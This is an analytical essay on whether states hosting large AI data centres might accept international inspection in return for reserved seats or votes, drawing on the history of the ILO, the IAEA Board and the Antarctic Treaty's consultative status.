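# Giving advanced states decision rights in return for inspection: precedents and prospects for AI

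## What is exchanged: inspections, seats and votes

Some international organisations give a few members decision rights that the rest lack. Any one of five states can block a resolution of the UN Security Council. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic distress, members with larger economies cast more votes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities, reserves seats on its governing Board for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. Governments and researchers are now discussing an inspecting body for artificial intelligence, and most of its work would fall in the few states that host the largest AI data centres or whose companies run them. Would a state that hosts much of the world's AI computing admit foreign inspectors in return for a guaranteed seat on the body that sends them?

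Nobody has yet proposed that bargain to a government as a treaty. As of early December 2026, no international agreement is known to send inspectors into AI data centres. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) dates from July, but in September leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, were still asking UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the call, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The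 United States and China, the two states that matter most, have dealt with each other directly, but their agreements fall short of a right to enter buildings. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to open a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

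### What an inspector would check

States worry about dangerous AI models, but an inspector cannot walk into a building and measure danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a direct ban on dangerous development as unworkable for now, because people understand the dangers too poorly, and falls back on a proxy: checking that nobody is using AI chips for a large training run. The size of a run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into building the model. Roughly,

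training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × running time in seconds.

For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. The measure is attractive because it depends on physical chips, which take up floor space, draw electricity and have to be bought.

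An agreement built this way needs a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. The drafters can state it as a total number of operations or as a processing speed. Inspectors can roughly estimate a site's maximum speed by counting its chips on one visit. A limit on total operations is more demanding, because inspectors need logs or permanent monitoring to know what the chips were doing for months. Either kind of threshold lets inspectors leave small computers alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts that exclusion first, mainly to spare people who pose little risk from having to comply.

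Proposals for the remaining sites differ widely in how much they would require. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would confine inspection to the largest clusters of chips, and suggests that inspectors might only open randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with remote monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have parties accept continuous on-site verification of how they use their chips, with inspectors present in person. It also allows limits on how fast chips can pass data to each other. Large-scale training needs constant, rapid exchange among many chips, while answering users' questions can work with less, so slower connections would hamper forbidden training while still letting the chips answer questions.

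To find chips that a state has not declared, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows several IAEA practices, including tamper-evident cameras and checks of building designs for hidden rooms, and adds infrared satellite images. It concedes that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller clusters, which are harder to find. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) cautions that verification mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both countries need more research and testing.

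### The parts of the burden

Outside inspection places several burdens on a state, and they can vary independently. The state has to let foreign officials into its facilities. Before they arrive, it has to report where its chips are, how many it has and perhaps what they are running, which may reveal more than the visit itself. Someone has to pay for the cameras and for the staff who escort the inspectors. Inspection can also delay a developer, who may have to pause a run or wait for clearance while rivals carry on.

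The risk of exposing secrets is probably the hardest part of inspection to compensate for. A data centre may hold the files that make up a valuable model, its customers' data, and work for an army or an intelligence service. The draft treaty would vary the verification method according to how sensitive a site is for national security. That lowers the burden, but if sensitive sites got lighter checks, the agreement would be weakest where other states have most reason for suspicion. Governments have resisted this kind of exposure before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other means of watching from outside.

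AI poses a further difficulty where private companies own the data centres, because the companies bear much of the cost and delay and most of the commercial risk, while the government gets the seat. A vote on an international board is worth little to a firm that fears for its trade secrets, unless the government uses the vote to protect them or compensates the firm some other way. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only technical feasibility, setting aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, so a method that passes its test may still be one that no government would accept.

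Who carries the burden of inspection depends on how drafters write the rule. An activity-based rule assigns duties or rights according to what a state does. A compute threshold is one example, since anyone who runs a large enough facility gets inspectors. A status-based rule assigns them by identity, as when a treaty names the states it privileges. The Antarctic Treaty uses both kinds. *Legitimacy of the Antarctic Treaty System* explains that the twelve original signatories take part in decisions unconditionally, whereas later members do so only while they carry out substantial research there. An agreement that ties inspections to activity and seats to status is likely to cause trouble, because a state could close its data centres, or move them abroad, and keep its seat.

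### What a seat or a vote is worth

The weakest governance privilege is the right to attend and speak without voting. A reserved seat adds a vote, and its holder doesn't have to win an election. The holder can also take part every year, which matters in a body where much of the work happens before anyone votes. Weighted voting goes further by giving some members more votes than others. At ITER, the international fusion energy project, the European Union has about 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%, according to an informal survey by the research organisation Forethought, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026).

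A veto is the power to block a decision alone. A treaty can grant one explicitly, as the UN Charter does, or create one through its voting threshold. If a decision needs a share *q* of all votes, any member holding more than 1 − *q* can block it. The IMF requires 85% for amendments and for changes to members' quotas, so a member needs more than 15% to block them, and only the United States has that much. Small changes in a threshold can matter a lot. Under the first rules of Intelsat, an organisation for satellite communications, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required the support of at least some Europeans. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the Americans could reach without any European support.

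Control over who else is admitted belongs at the top of the scale, because it affects every later vote. ITER requires unanimity to admit new members, so any existing member can keep a newcomer out. The ranking is rough because the value of any privilege depends on what the body decides, and a veto over minor matters is worth less than an ordinary vote on something important.

The governing board of an inspecting body sets the budget, and with it the number of inspectors. It approves the rules on how often inspectors visit, what equipment they may bring and what they may copy. It usually has a say in who runs the staff. When inspectors report something suspicious, the board decides whether the state has broken the agreement. The IAEA's Board needs a two-thirds majority for the budget and for choosing the Director General, and a simple majority for most other business.

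A state under inspection has good reason to want a part in these decisions, and some of what it would do with a seat is harmless or even useful, such as insisting on better protection for secrets. But if it can veto a finding that it is in breach, the other members have given it decision rights in return for inspections whose results they may be unable to use. Past a certain point, then, granting an inspected state more decision rights makes the inspections less useful. A rule that no state votes on its own case would help, although a friendly state with a veto could still block the finding.

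### Three payments that look alike

Members of an organisation may give a powerful state a special seat because it accepts inspection, because it supplies money, materials or expertise, or because it has power that the others cannot ignore and the organisation would achieve little without it. A special seat is therefore not enough to show that the state accepted inspection in return.

The World Bank gives members votes in return for resources, and its history shows that such an arrangement can outlast its original reason. Votes follow ownership shares, which were close to members' contributions when the Bank was founded. According to a passage that Forethought quotes, some large shareholders, above all the United States, now have influence out of proportion to their current costs. At Intelsat, a member's power seems to have mattered more. The United States could have built a satellite system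 alone, but it gave up some control to get the good publicity of an international organisation, and the other members accepted American dominance of the votes. On Forethought's tentative reading, the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, lost the United States as a member because its members would not agree to weighted voting in 1994.

We can test what a state's privileges are given in return for by asking whether it would lose them if it stopped accepting inspections or making contributions. If it would keep its seat after expelling the inspectors, the seat does not depend on continued inspection, even if speeches at the signing ceremony said it did. Similarly, if it would keep its votes after it stopped contributing, the votes do not depend on continued contributions. If a privilege would survive both changes, the state's power is the most likely explanation.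 Negotiating records can settle some doubtful cases, since they may show what a state demanded and what it offered in return. If members with many inspections and little influence get no special seat, inspection is probably not what earns one.

A high-compute state, meaning one with enough AI computing capacity to undergo most of the inspections under an agreement, would probably qualify for a reserved seat on all three grounds. It would receive the inspectors, it could lend chips and experts, and an agreement without it would leave out much of the activity the members wanted to check. It would therefore be hard to tell why such a state had been given a seat, unless the treaty made the seat conditional on one of the three grounds.

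### Legitimacy and sovereign equality

An inspecting body will sometimes rule against its members, so it needs legitimacy, which means that members have reason to accept its rulings. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, also distinguish having reason to accept a ruling from actually accepting it. For them, a legitimate institution has the right to rule, and those under its rules have reasons to comply even with rules they dislike. In their example, a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has a reason to obey even the ones he thinks useless.

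Buchanan and Keohane include consent in their standard for legitimacy, but they do not think the consent of states is enough. Many governments are undemocratic and violate their citizens' rights, so their consent cannot make an institution legitimate. Weak democracies often join because staying out would do them too much harm, which makes their consent hardly voluntary. Buchanan and Keohane still hold a strong presumption that an institution needs the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights. On this view, an AI body would gain no legitimacy from China's consent, even though China's signature would make it far more useful.

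Two of their three substantive criteria concern results. "Minimal moral acceptability" means that the institution does not persist in violating basic human rights. "Comparative benefit" means that it provides something states could not get otherwise, and that no feasible alternative would do significantly better. The third criterion, "institutional integrity", concerns procedure and requires that the institution's conduct not diverge badly from its stated rules and goals. They cite research showing that in the 1990s the IMF relaxed enforcement for borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. An inspecting body that was lenient with the holders of its reserved seats would fail the integrity criterion in the same way.

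Because outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these criteria, Buchanan and Keohane also require it to be open. It must release the information others need to judge it and let them contest whom it answers to. They argue that accountability alone is not enough, since the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but chiefly to its biggest donors. Such openness is hard to reconcile with inspection, which works only if inspectors keep much of what they see confidential. An inspection body could publish its budget, methods and votes and still leave outsiders unable to judge a disputed finding.

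They treat the three substantive criteria as counting principles, meaning that an institution's claim is stronger the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. A privilege that offends some members might therefore be tolerable if it brought in a state without which inspection would achieve little.

Reserved seats conflict with sovereign equality, the principle that states have the same legal standing however much they differ in power. The UN Charter names this principle as a foundation of the organisation. Early international organisations took it to require unanimity, since imposing a decision on a state against its will seemed to violate its sovereignty. States later accepted majority votes, first in technical bodies with narrow powers. They gave up their individual vetoes but remained equal because each had one vote. A reserved seat strains the principle more directly because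 it makes a difference in power part of the law.

Defenders of unequal rights can appeal to unequal stakes. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that the philosopher Thomas Christiano's account of democracy would make international law illegitimate if states had equal votes but unequal stakes. For AI, it is far from clear which states this argument favours. The state that hosts the data centres has more to lose from inspection, but a state with no data centres may have just as much to lose from what the models do. Buchanan and Keohane argue instead that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than outside it. This is a reason to offer powerful states something in return for joining, but not to make it permanent. Buchanan and Keohane also want the terms of accountability to stay open to revision, so a seat that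 lapses when its holder turns inspectors away should meet their standard better than one that only the holder can give up.

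## 1955 to 1957: the nuclear agency reserves seats for its suppliers

States reserved seats for industrially advanced countries long before nuclear inspections began. The peace conference of 1919 created the International Labour Organization (ILO) to set common standards for working conditions, and gave governments twelve seats on its Governing Body. The Treaty of Versailles, reproduced in the State Department's *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*, reserved eight of those seats for the member states "of the chief industrial importance". If states disagreed about who qualified, the Council of the League of Nations would decide.

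Britain had wanted permanent seats for the five leading victors of the war. The Belgian delegate, Emile Vandervelde, did not think that winning a war qualified anyone to govern labour standards, and the conference left the choice to a committee of experts, as Gidney recounts in *The Development Dichotomy*. The committee gave the leading state on each of seven measures 100 points and the others a proportionate share. Four measures captured size: industrial workers, horsepower used in industry, merchant shipping and length of railways. The other three captured development, by dividing workers and horsepower by population and railways by land area. The total was

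score = 2 × (workers + horsepower + shipping) + railways + the three relative measures.

The committee's first list contained six European states, the United States and Japan. India objected that industrial importance ought to mean the size of an economy. A 1921 table compares 18 states, leaving out the United States because it had not joined. India ranks fourth on the four measures of size combined and second to last on the three relative measures. Its weighted total is about 252 points, against 214 for Switzerland, which held a seat. India was then a British colony and a British minister appointed its delegates, so a seat for India gave the British Empire another seat. In October 1922 the New Zealand Herald's *The League of Nations* reported that India had won and Switzerland had lost its seat, which gave the Empire three of the eight seats. The ILO sent no inspectors into factories, so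 states can't have received these seats in return for admitting them. But the dispute showed that whoever chooses the measure of "advanced" can strongly influence which states get seats.

The first plan for nuclear inspection offered the inspected states no privileges. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous stages of nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. No state could have vetoed punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first and would not give up its veto. A UN commission then argued for six years over what inspectors would be allowed to see and measure, achieving almost nothing, and the UN dissolved it in 1952, as Mayhew (2026) writes in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*.

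### The draft of 1955

In December 1953 President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal, under which states with nuclear material would give some of it to an international agency to distribute for peaceful uses. The agency would depend on its suppliers, and the first American outline, of March 1954, put the principal contributors on its governing Board. It also left room to give them special voting rights on matters such as who would receive the material. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) reports that the negotiators considered weighting votes by contribution, but could not find a good way to compare a ton of uranium with a shipment of enriched fuel. They also considered naming permanent members, but dropped the idea because nobody could devise criteria that would still make sense decades later. Bechhoefer and Stein had both advised the American side, so they knew the negotiations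 well and had some stake in defending the result.

Eight states did the early drafting: the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. Most were included because they produced uranium, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*. Their draft of August 1955 provided for a Board of 16. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and fissionable material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium. Another five would go to the main producers of "source material", chiefly natural uranium. The General Conference, made up of all member states, would elect only the remaining six.

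The United States sent the draft to 84 governments. Israel replied that no other major organisation used "so tortuous a method for the selection of its governing body". The Soviet Union had at first insisted that no member should have a privileged position, but by October 1955 it was asking for permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including itself.

### Twelve states in Washington

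The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the drafting group, which met in Washington from February to April 1956. Most of the twelve members accepted some guaranteed seats for the leading contributors, but they disagreed more about seats for uranium producers. Belgium, whose uranium came from its colony in the Congo, argued that without the producers "there would be no Agency", and that they were due representation "as a right accruing to them as producers". India's delegate expected a few industrial countries to dominate the Board and warned that this would bring about "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any that has been experienced hitherto".

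Governments outside the talks objected too. Denmark saw the producers' seats as "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Egypt asked that any state claiming a seat because of its superiority in atomic energy be made to prove that superiority. The demand was fair, because some states still kept their uranium output secret and the drafters of 1955 had had to name the producers instead of ranking them, but nobody met it. The ILO had at least published a formula that India could attack, whereas the nuclear negotiators settled on the phrase "most advanced" and never said how to measure it.

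India also proposed the compromise, which divided the world into eight regions and would give Board seats to the five most advanced states and to the most advanced state in each region that had none of the five. The formula named no states, but the negotiators knew which ones it meant. Fischer points out that it gave nine of the twelve negotiating states a more or less permanent seat, including India, as the leading state in South Asia. The other three, Belgium, Czechoslovakia and Portugal, could expect to serve every second year, although Belgium had claimed a right to a seat.

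The twelve also dropped the earlier drafts' requirement that a state contribute to the agency to hold one of the unelected seats. Under the new text, a state only had to be advanced, or be a producer or supplier of the right kind.

### The conference of 1956 and the first Board

More than 80 states met in New York in September 1956 to settle the Statute, the agency's founding treaty. Denmark and Iran tried to restore at least part of the condition by having the Board consider contributions when it chose the most advanced members. The Danish delegate thought it obvious that no such member should sit "if that member were not willing to make contributions". South Africa answered that nobody could say what counted as a contribution or how much it was worth, the same difficulty that had already defeated weighted voting. Denmark and Iran withdrew the amendment.

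The Philippines proposed to turn the producers' and supplier's seats into elected ones, but did not press for a vote. Liberia asked for separate regions for Africa and the Middle East, and lost by 31 votes to 15. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria wanted a guarantee of two elected seats for the combined region. Their amendment needed a two-thirds majority and failed, with 26 votes for, 26 against and 18 abstentions. The United States and the Soviet Union both urged delegates not to change the formula for Board seats. Bechhoefer and Stein report that the critics won two concessions, a chance to review the Statute after five years and all six elected places on the commission that prepared the agency's opening. The conference then approved the article on the Board by 71 votes to 1.

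That article, Article VI, stands in its original form in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957). It provided for two kinds of seat. The outgoing Board filled the designated seats and the General Conference filled the elected ones. Since no outgoing Board existed in 1957, the preparatory commission made the first designations. The first Board had 23 members, 13 of them designated, as Mayhew lists them:

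| Route to the seat | First holders, October 1957 |
|---|---|
| Designated: five most advanced in atomic technology | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| Designated: most advanced in each remaining region | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
| Designated: two of four named uranium producers | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| Designated: a supplier of technical assistance | Sweden |
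| Elected by the General Conference | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, South Korea, Turkey |

A state could become or cease to be one of the "most advanced" over time, but the rule for uranium producers listed Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal by name. The negotiators expected other countries to begin mining uranium on a large scale within a few years, so the list was likely to become outdated quickly.

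Africa and the Middle East fared badly in the first election. South Africa held their designated seat, and Egypt won the one elected seat set aside for the region. Some governments believed that the Washington negotiators had also promised the region one of the three elected seats not tied to any region. Morocco stood for that seat and lost. South Africa later told the Board that the broken understanding had created a "psychological situation of mistrust". In 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats to address the grievance, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African state. Britain then suggested inviting two African states to take part in the Board's meetings without a vote. Some members called this second-class membership, but Ghana and Tunisia accepted. The two extra seats took effect in 1963.

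### Whom the inspectors could reach

It is tempting to read Article VI as a bargain in which the advanced states accepted inspection and received seats in return. The rest of the Statute does not support this. Safeguards, the accounting checks and inspections by which the agency tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, did not apply to a state simply because it had joined. They applied in three cases:

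- when a state received material, equipment or other help through an agency project;
- when the parties to an agreement between states asked the agency to check it;
- when a state asked the agency to inspect some of its own activities.

Thailand added the third case through an amendment that delegates suspected the Americans had inspired. Some delegates thought it naive because they could not imagine a government choosing to be inspected. The amendment later became a legal basis for much wider inspection.

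A state that received help had to accept heavy obligations. The agency could examine a reactor's design before approving it, require operating records and reports, and send inspectors with "access at all times to all places and data" needed to account for the material. It also had a say in reprocessing, the chemical treatment that recovers plutonium from used fuel. If inspectors found a violation and the state did not correct it, the agency could stop its help and demand the material back. Bechhoefer and Stein called these powers unprecedented.

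India fought the safeguards harder than anyone. It objected to safeguards on natural uranium because countries with their own mines would escape a control that importers had to accept. It also objected to a clause that let the agency take custody of any recovered plutonium a state did not immediately need. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha said this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries they helped. France and Switzerland found a compromise that let a state keep, under inspection, whatever it could use for research or in reactors it had already built or begun to build. Safeguards took up about half of the conference's debates, and almost all of the argument was about how they would affect recipients.

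The leading suppliers had much less to worry about. Bechhoefer and Stein expected that the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union would not ask the agency for help in the foreseeable future. Inspectors would therefore have no reason to visit them unless they volunteered. According to Fischer, members' only legal obligation was to pay a share of the agency's costs. The Philippines proposed that any team investigating a diversion to military use include one inspector from the Soviet Union and two from the other four leading states, so the advanced states would have supplied the inspectors for the rest. The proposal found little support and the Philippines dropped it.

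### What the seats paid for

Some designated members, such as India, Japan and Brazil, could expect inspection because they were building up nuclear programmes and might well turn to the agency for fuel or equipment. But any state that took the same help would have had to accept the same inspectors, even if it never won a place on the Board. Pakistan and Indonesia, for example, had no designated seats. Under the Statute, states accepted inspection in return for nuclear material and assistance, not votes.

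Openness was also not a criterion for a designated seat. Fischer notes that Article VI refers to "the technology of atomic energy" without the word "peaceful". In theory, a state with a large weapons programme and no civil reactors could qualify, although the agency would have no right to inspect anything there.

Supply and expertise explain much more about the reserved seats. The United States had brought several of the first negotiating countries into the talks because they had uranium. Every early draft tied the reserved seats to contributions, and the final text still reserved a seat for a supplier of technical assistance. The Soviet Union also promised 50 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels reactors and bombs. At the end of the conference, the United States offered 5,000 kilograms and promised to match whatever other countries gave before July 1960.

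Even so, the seats did not depend on delivery. Under the text in the United Nations Treaty Series, members "may" make material available in amounts they think advisable. A state that had announced an offer had to deliver when the agency asked, but it was free to offer nothing. The five leading states could therefore stop contributing without losing their seats, just as they could hold them without admitting an inspector. South Africa's objection suggests that one reason for this was the difficulty of measuring contributions, so the lack of a delivery requirement does not prove that the negotiators had stopped caring about supply.

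They also cared about power. The Statute could not take effect until 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Any three of those five could therefore have prevented the agency from opening. Most plausibly, the advanced states gained their claim to seats because they were expected to be suppliers, and kept it after they were no longer obliged to supply because they were important to the whole enterprise.

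Much of the nuclear material was supplied outside the agency. Members of the US Congress preferred to send it directly to countries they trusted, under American inspection, and by the end of 1959 the United States had made cooperation agreements with 42 countries. The agency never became the bank for nuclear material that Eisenhower had imagined, and its projects were few and mostly small. The five leading states still kept their seats on the Board.

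### What a seat conferred

The Board had more power than most bodies of its kind. In most UN agencies the conference of all members makes the final decisions, but the IAEA's General Conference could only approve the Board's budget or return it with comments. The Board drew up the rules for safeguards and approved agreements with individual states. It chose the Director General, subject to the General Conference's approval. It reported any violation it found directly to the UN.

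A designated seat was also easier to keep than an elected one. Elected members served for two years and could not stand again immediately. The ten states designated as most advanced served for one year at a time, but the Board could designate them again any number of times, and they sat on the Board themselves.

No state had a veto on the Board, where each member had one vote and a simple majority could find a state in violation of its agreement. The Statute required a two-thirds majority only for the amount of the budget, but the Board could extend that requirement to other subjects. A veto was possible only later, if the Security Council considered acting on a violation that the Board had reported.

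The two-thirds rule counts only members who are present and vote for or against. If *N* members vote, a proposal fails once more than a third of them oppose it, so the smallest number that can block is

blocking votes = (*N* ÷ 3, rounded down) + 1.

When all 23 members of the first Board voted, a proposal needed 16 votes, so eight members could block it. Governments have since enlarged the Board to 35 members, mainly through an amendment of 1970. Today 13 members hold designated seats and 22 hold elected ones, and it takes 12 to block a proposal when all vote.

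| If every member votes | First Board | Today's Board |
|---|---|---|
| Designated and elected members | 13 and 10 | 13 and 22 |
| Needed for a two-thirds majority | 16 | 24 |
| Needed to block it | 8 | 12 |
| Needed for a simple majority | 12 | 18 |

In 1957 the designated members could block a decision that needed a two-thirds majority, even if five of them voted for it. They can still do so today, but only if no more than one of them votes for it. The five most advanced states could not block a decision by themselves on the first Board unless at least nine other members abstained, which would have left 14 votes and made five enough to block. The elected members could also block these decisions in 1957 and still can, so the two-thirds rule has protected both groups.

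Enlarging the Board changed ordinary decisions more than those that needed a two-thirds majority. The 13 designated members were a majority of the first Board, so by voting together they could settle any ordinary question, including the choice of designated members for the following year. But the 13 included both the United States and the Soviet Union, and they seldom voted as a bloc. By 1961 the Soviet delegate was complaining about an "automatic voting majority" of the Western powers and their allies, which included both elected and designated members. On today's Board the 13 designated members are five votes short of a simple majority, and the 22 elected members have four more than they need.

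## 1959 to 2026: Antarctic decision rights earned by research

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959, two years after the nuclear agency opened. Unlike the agency's Statute, the treaty requires newcomers to earn decision rights through research. It also opens every member's stations in Antarctica to inspectors, whereas the Statute mainly subjected states that asked for the agency's help to inspection.

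The twelve states that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 had worked together in the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme of 1957 and 1958. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. The Treaty set the dispute aside. It does not require any state to give up its claim, but no state may make a new one while the Treaty is in force. The Treaty also forbids military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions south of 60 degrees south latitude.

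### Who decides and who inspects

Article IX, as reproduced in the US National Science Foundation's *The Antarctic Treaty*, provides for regular meetings at which states agree on measures for the continent. The twelve original signatories may always take part. A state that joins later may take part only "during such time as" it shows its interest by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there", for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. The treaty does not define "substantial". States that qualify by either route are called Consultative Parties.

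A measure takes effect only when every Consultative Party entitled to attend the meeting has approved it, so any of them can block it. Only Consultative Parties can vote to amend the Treaty, but any other member that does not ratify an amendment within two years of its taking effect counts as having withdrawn.

Article VII lets each Consultative Party appoint observers from among its own nationals to carry out inspections, with "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica". Stations, equipment, and any ships or aircraft that are loading or unloading must be open to them. Every member must announce its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel in advance.

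Only Consultative Parties may send inspectors, but every member must admit them. Inspectors' reports go to the Consultative Parties' representatives. Until 1983, other members could not attend the Consultative Parties' meetings, so their stations could be inspected and the findings discussed without them present.

This makes it hard to see decision rights as something given in return for accepting inspection. Under the Treaty's text, a later member that gave up research would lose both its vote and its right to inspect, but any station it kept would stay open to everyone else's inspectors. Turning inspectors away would breach the Treaty, but the text doesn't make loss of the vote a penalty. Votes and inspections tend to go together because running a station is the usual way to earn a vote and also gives inspectors something to visit. In return for opening its own stations, a Consultative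 Party gets the right to enter other states' stations.

The United States had a further reason to want inspection. Herman Phleger, its chief negotiator, told the Senate that inspection would give "practical experience" for later arms agreements, which Moscow was then refusing. This account comes from *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, and written by a former official who led an American inspection in 2020. The Soviet Union, which opposed inspection elsewhere, probably found it easier to accept in Antarctica, because a research station there held few secrets and did not stand on Soviet soil.

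The Americans also insisted that each state be free to inspect alone, after bad experiences with joint inspections during the Korean War. New Zealand made the first inspection in 1963, visiting two American stations, and the United States inspected Soviet stations the next year. By early 2024 states had carried out 60 inspections. They have the same right to inspect, but they need ships, aircraft and money to use it. CSIS credits the United States with 17 inspections, while China had made two. Britain had made only eight but had visited 138 sites. States with territorial claims mostly inspect the areas they claim, and Argentina and Chile have never inspected anywhere else. They may also use inspections to keep watch on land they regard as their own.

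The visits have caused little friction. In 2020 the American team gave the first station on its route about 36 hours' notice. All three stations it visited let it see everything, and it found no breach of the rules on peaceful use. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean 2026) reports that in January 2026 the United States inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations without announcing it beforehand.

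Members have been much worse at reporting. By 2023 only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022.

### From Poland to China

Nobody had to decide what "substantial" meant until Poland applied in 1977. Poland had joined the Treaty in 1961 and by then had three years of research and a station, according to the editorial *Achieving Consultative Party Status* (2017).

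The application exposed a gap in Article IX, which does not settle who judges whether a state has done enough research. The international lawyer Shibata (2024) explains in *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process* that Britain wanted a procedure for admitting new members. The United States thought existing members should only acknowledge the fact that a state had qualified, because doing the research already gave it a right to take part. The members adopted the American wording but required every Consultative Party to agree that the candidate had met the test, so in practice any one of them can keep a candidate out. They also expect candidates to approve the measures already in force.

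Fifteen states gained decision rights between 1977 and 1990. The dates in Pannatier (1994), in *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty*, show how much their waits varied:

| State | Joined the Treaty | Gained decision rights | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | June 1961 | July 1977 | 16 years |
| West Germany | February 1979 | March 1981 | 2 years |
| Brazil | May 1975 | September 1983 | 8 years |
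| India | August 1983 | September 1983 | 24 days |
| China | June 1983 | October 1985 | 2 years |
| Ecuador | September 1987 | November 1990 | 3 years |
| Netherlands | March 1967 | November 1990 | 23 years |

Some states joined the Treaty long before they applied for decision rights, so the intervals do not measure how long members took to decide. India's interval is still striking. Members treated a permanent station as a requirement for most candidates of the period, but neither India nor Brazil had one when its application came up. Pannatier judges that Poland and West Germany were doing significantly more research when they applied than Brazil, India, China, Uruguay or Ecuador were at theirs. He attributes the softer treatment of Brazil and India to pressure from outside the Treaty.

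### Malaysia's challenge at the United Nations

That pressure came from developing countries, led by Malaysia. From 1983 the UN General Assembly regularly debated the "Question of Antarctica". The Consultative Parties were then discussing rules for mining there, and the critics thought a small group of mostly rich states was about to divide up resources that belonged to everyone. Malaysia's ambassador, Zain-Azraai, called the Consultative Parties' power "exclusive", "total" and "unaccountable", since they alone made the rules, the rules covered every activity, and no other body could review them. Some critics wanted a universal organisation like the one planned for the deep seabed under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea.

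Pannatier finds most of this criticism unjustified. He argues that any UN member can join the Treaty, and that decisions should rest with states that know the continent first-hand. He also cites an opposing lawyer, Lucius Caflisch, who thinks the two classes of member made sense while Antarctic business was mainly scientific but became discriminatory once it included protecting the environment. Caflisch's argument is stronger, because experience of running a station is a good reason to listen to a state about research, but a much weaker reason to deny other states a vote on mining, or on an ice sheet whose melting would flood their coasts.

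The Consultative Parties changed a good deal in response. They gave votes to India and Brazil in 1983 and to China in 1985. In 1983 they also invited members without votes to attend their next meeting, and in 1985 they extended the invitation to all future regular meetings. These members may speak but take no part in decisions. The Consultative Parties also began publishing their documents. In 1991 they adopted the Environmental Protocol, which bans commercial mining and requires states to assess the environmental effects of their activities in Antarctica.

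The campaign then weakened. The General Assembly dropped the subject from its regular agenda in 2005, and Malaysia joined the Treaty in 2011 and began working towards consultative status. This does not show that the critics had come to see the system as legitimate, because the mining ban had removed the riches that many of them wanted to share, and India and China could now block decisions themselves. *Legitimacy of the Antarctic Treaty System* says the challenge could return if tourism or mining made money from Antarctica again.

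### What a research station proves

States with less influence than India usually still had to build a station to get a vote. In 1989 the members could not agree that Ecuador and the Netherlands had done enough to qualify. Ecuador opened a station the following March and had its vote by November. The Netherlands got its vote on the same day as Ecuador without building anything. Its scientists worked partly with other countries' expeditions, and it planned to rent much of a Polish station.

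A research station is expensive for a developing country. The lawyer F. M. Auburn argued in 1982 that this "high entry fee" discouraged poorer states from joining the Treaty, since they would have no say without paying it. The research requirement also gave states a reason to build where landing was easiest. By 2016 about half of all stations stood on the northern Antarctic Peninsula and nearby islands, where they occupied scarce ice-free ground that penguins and seals also use.

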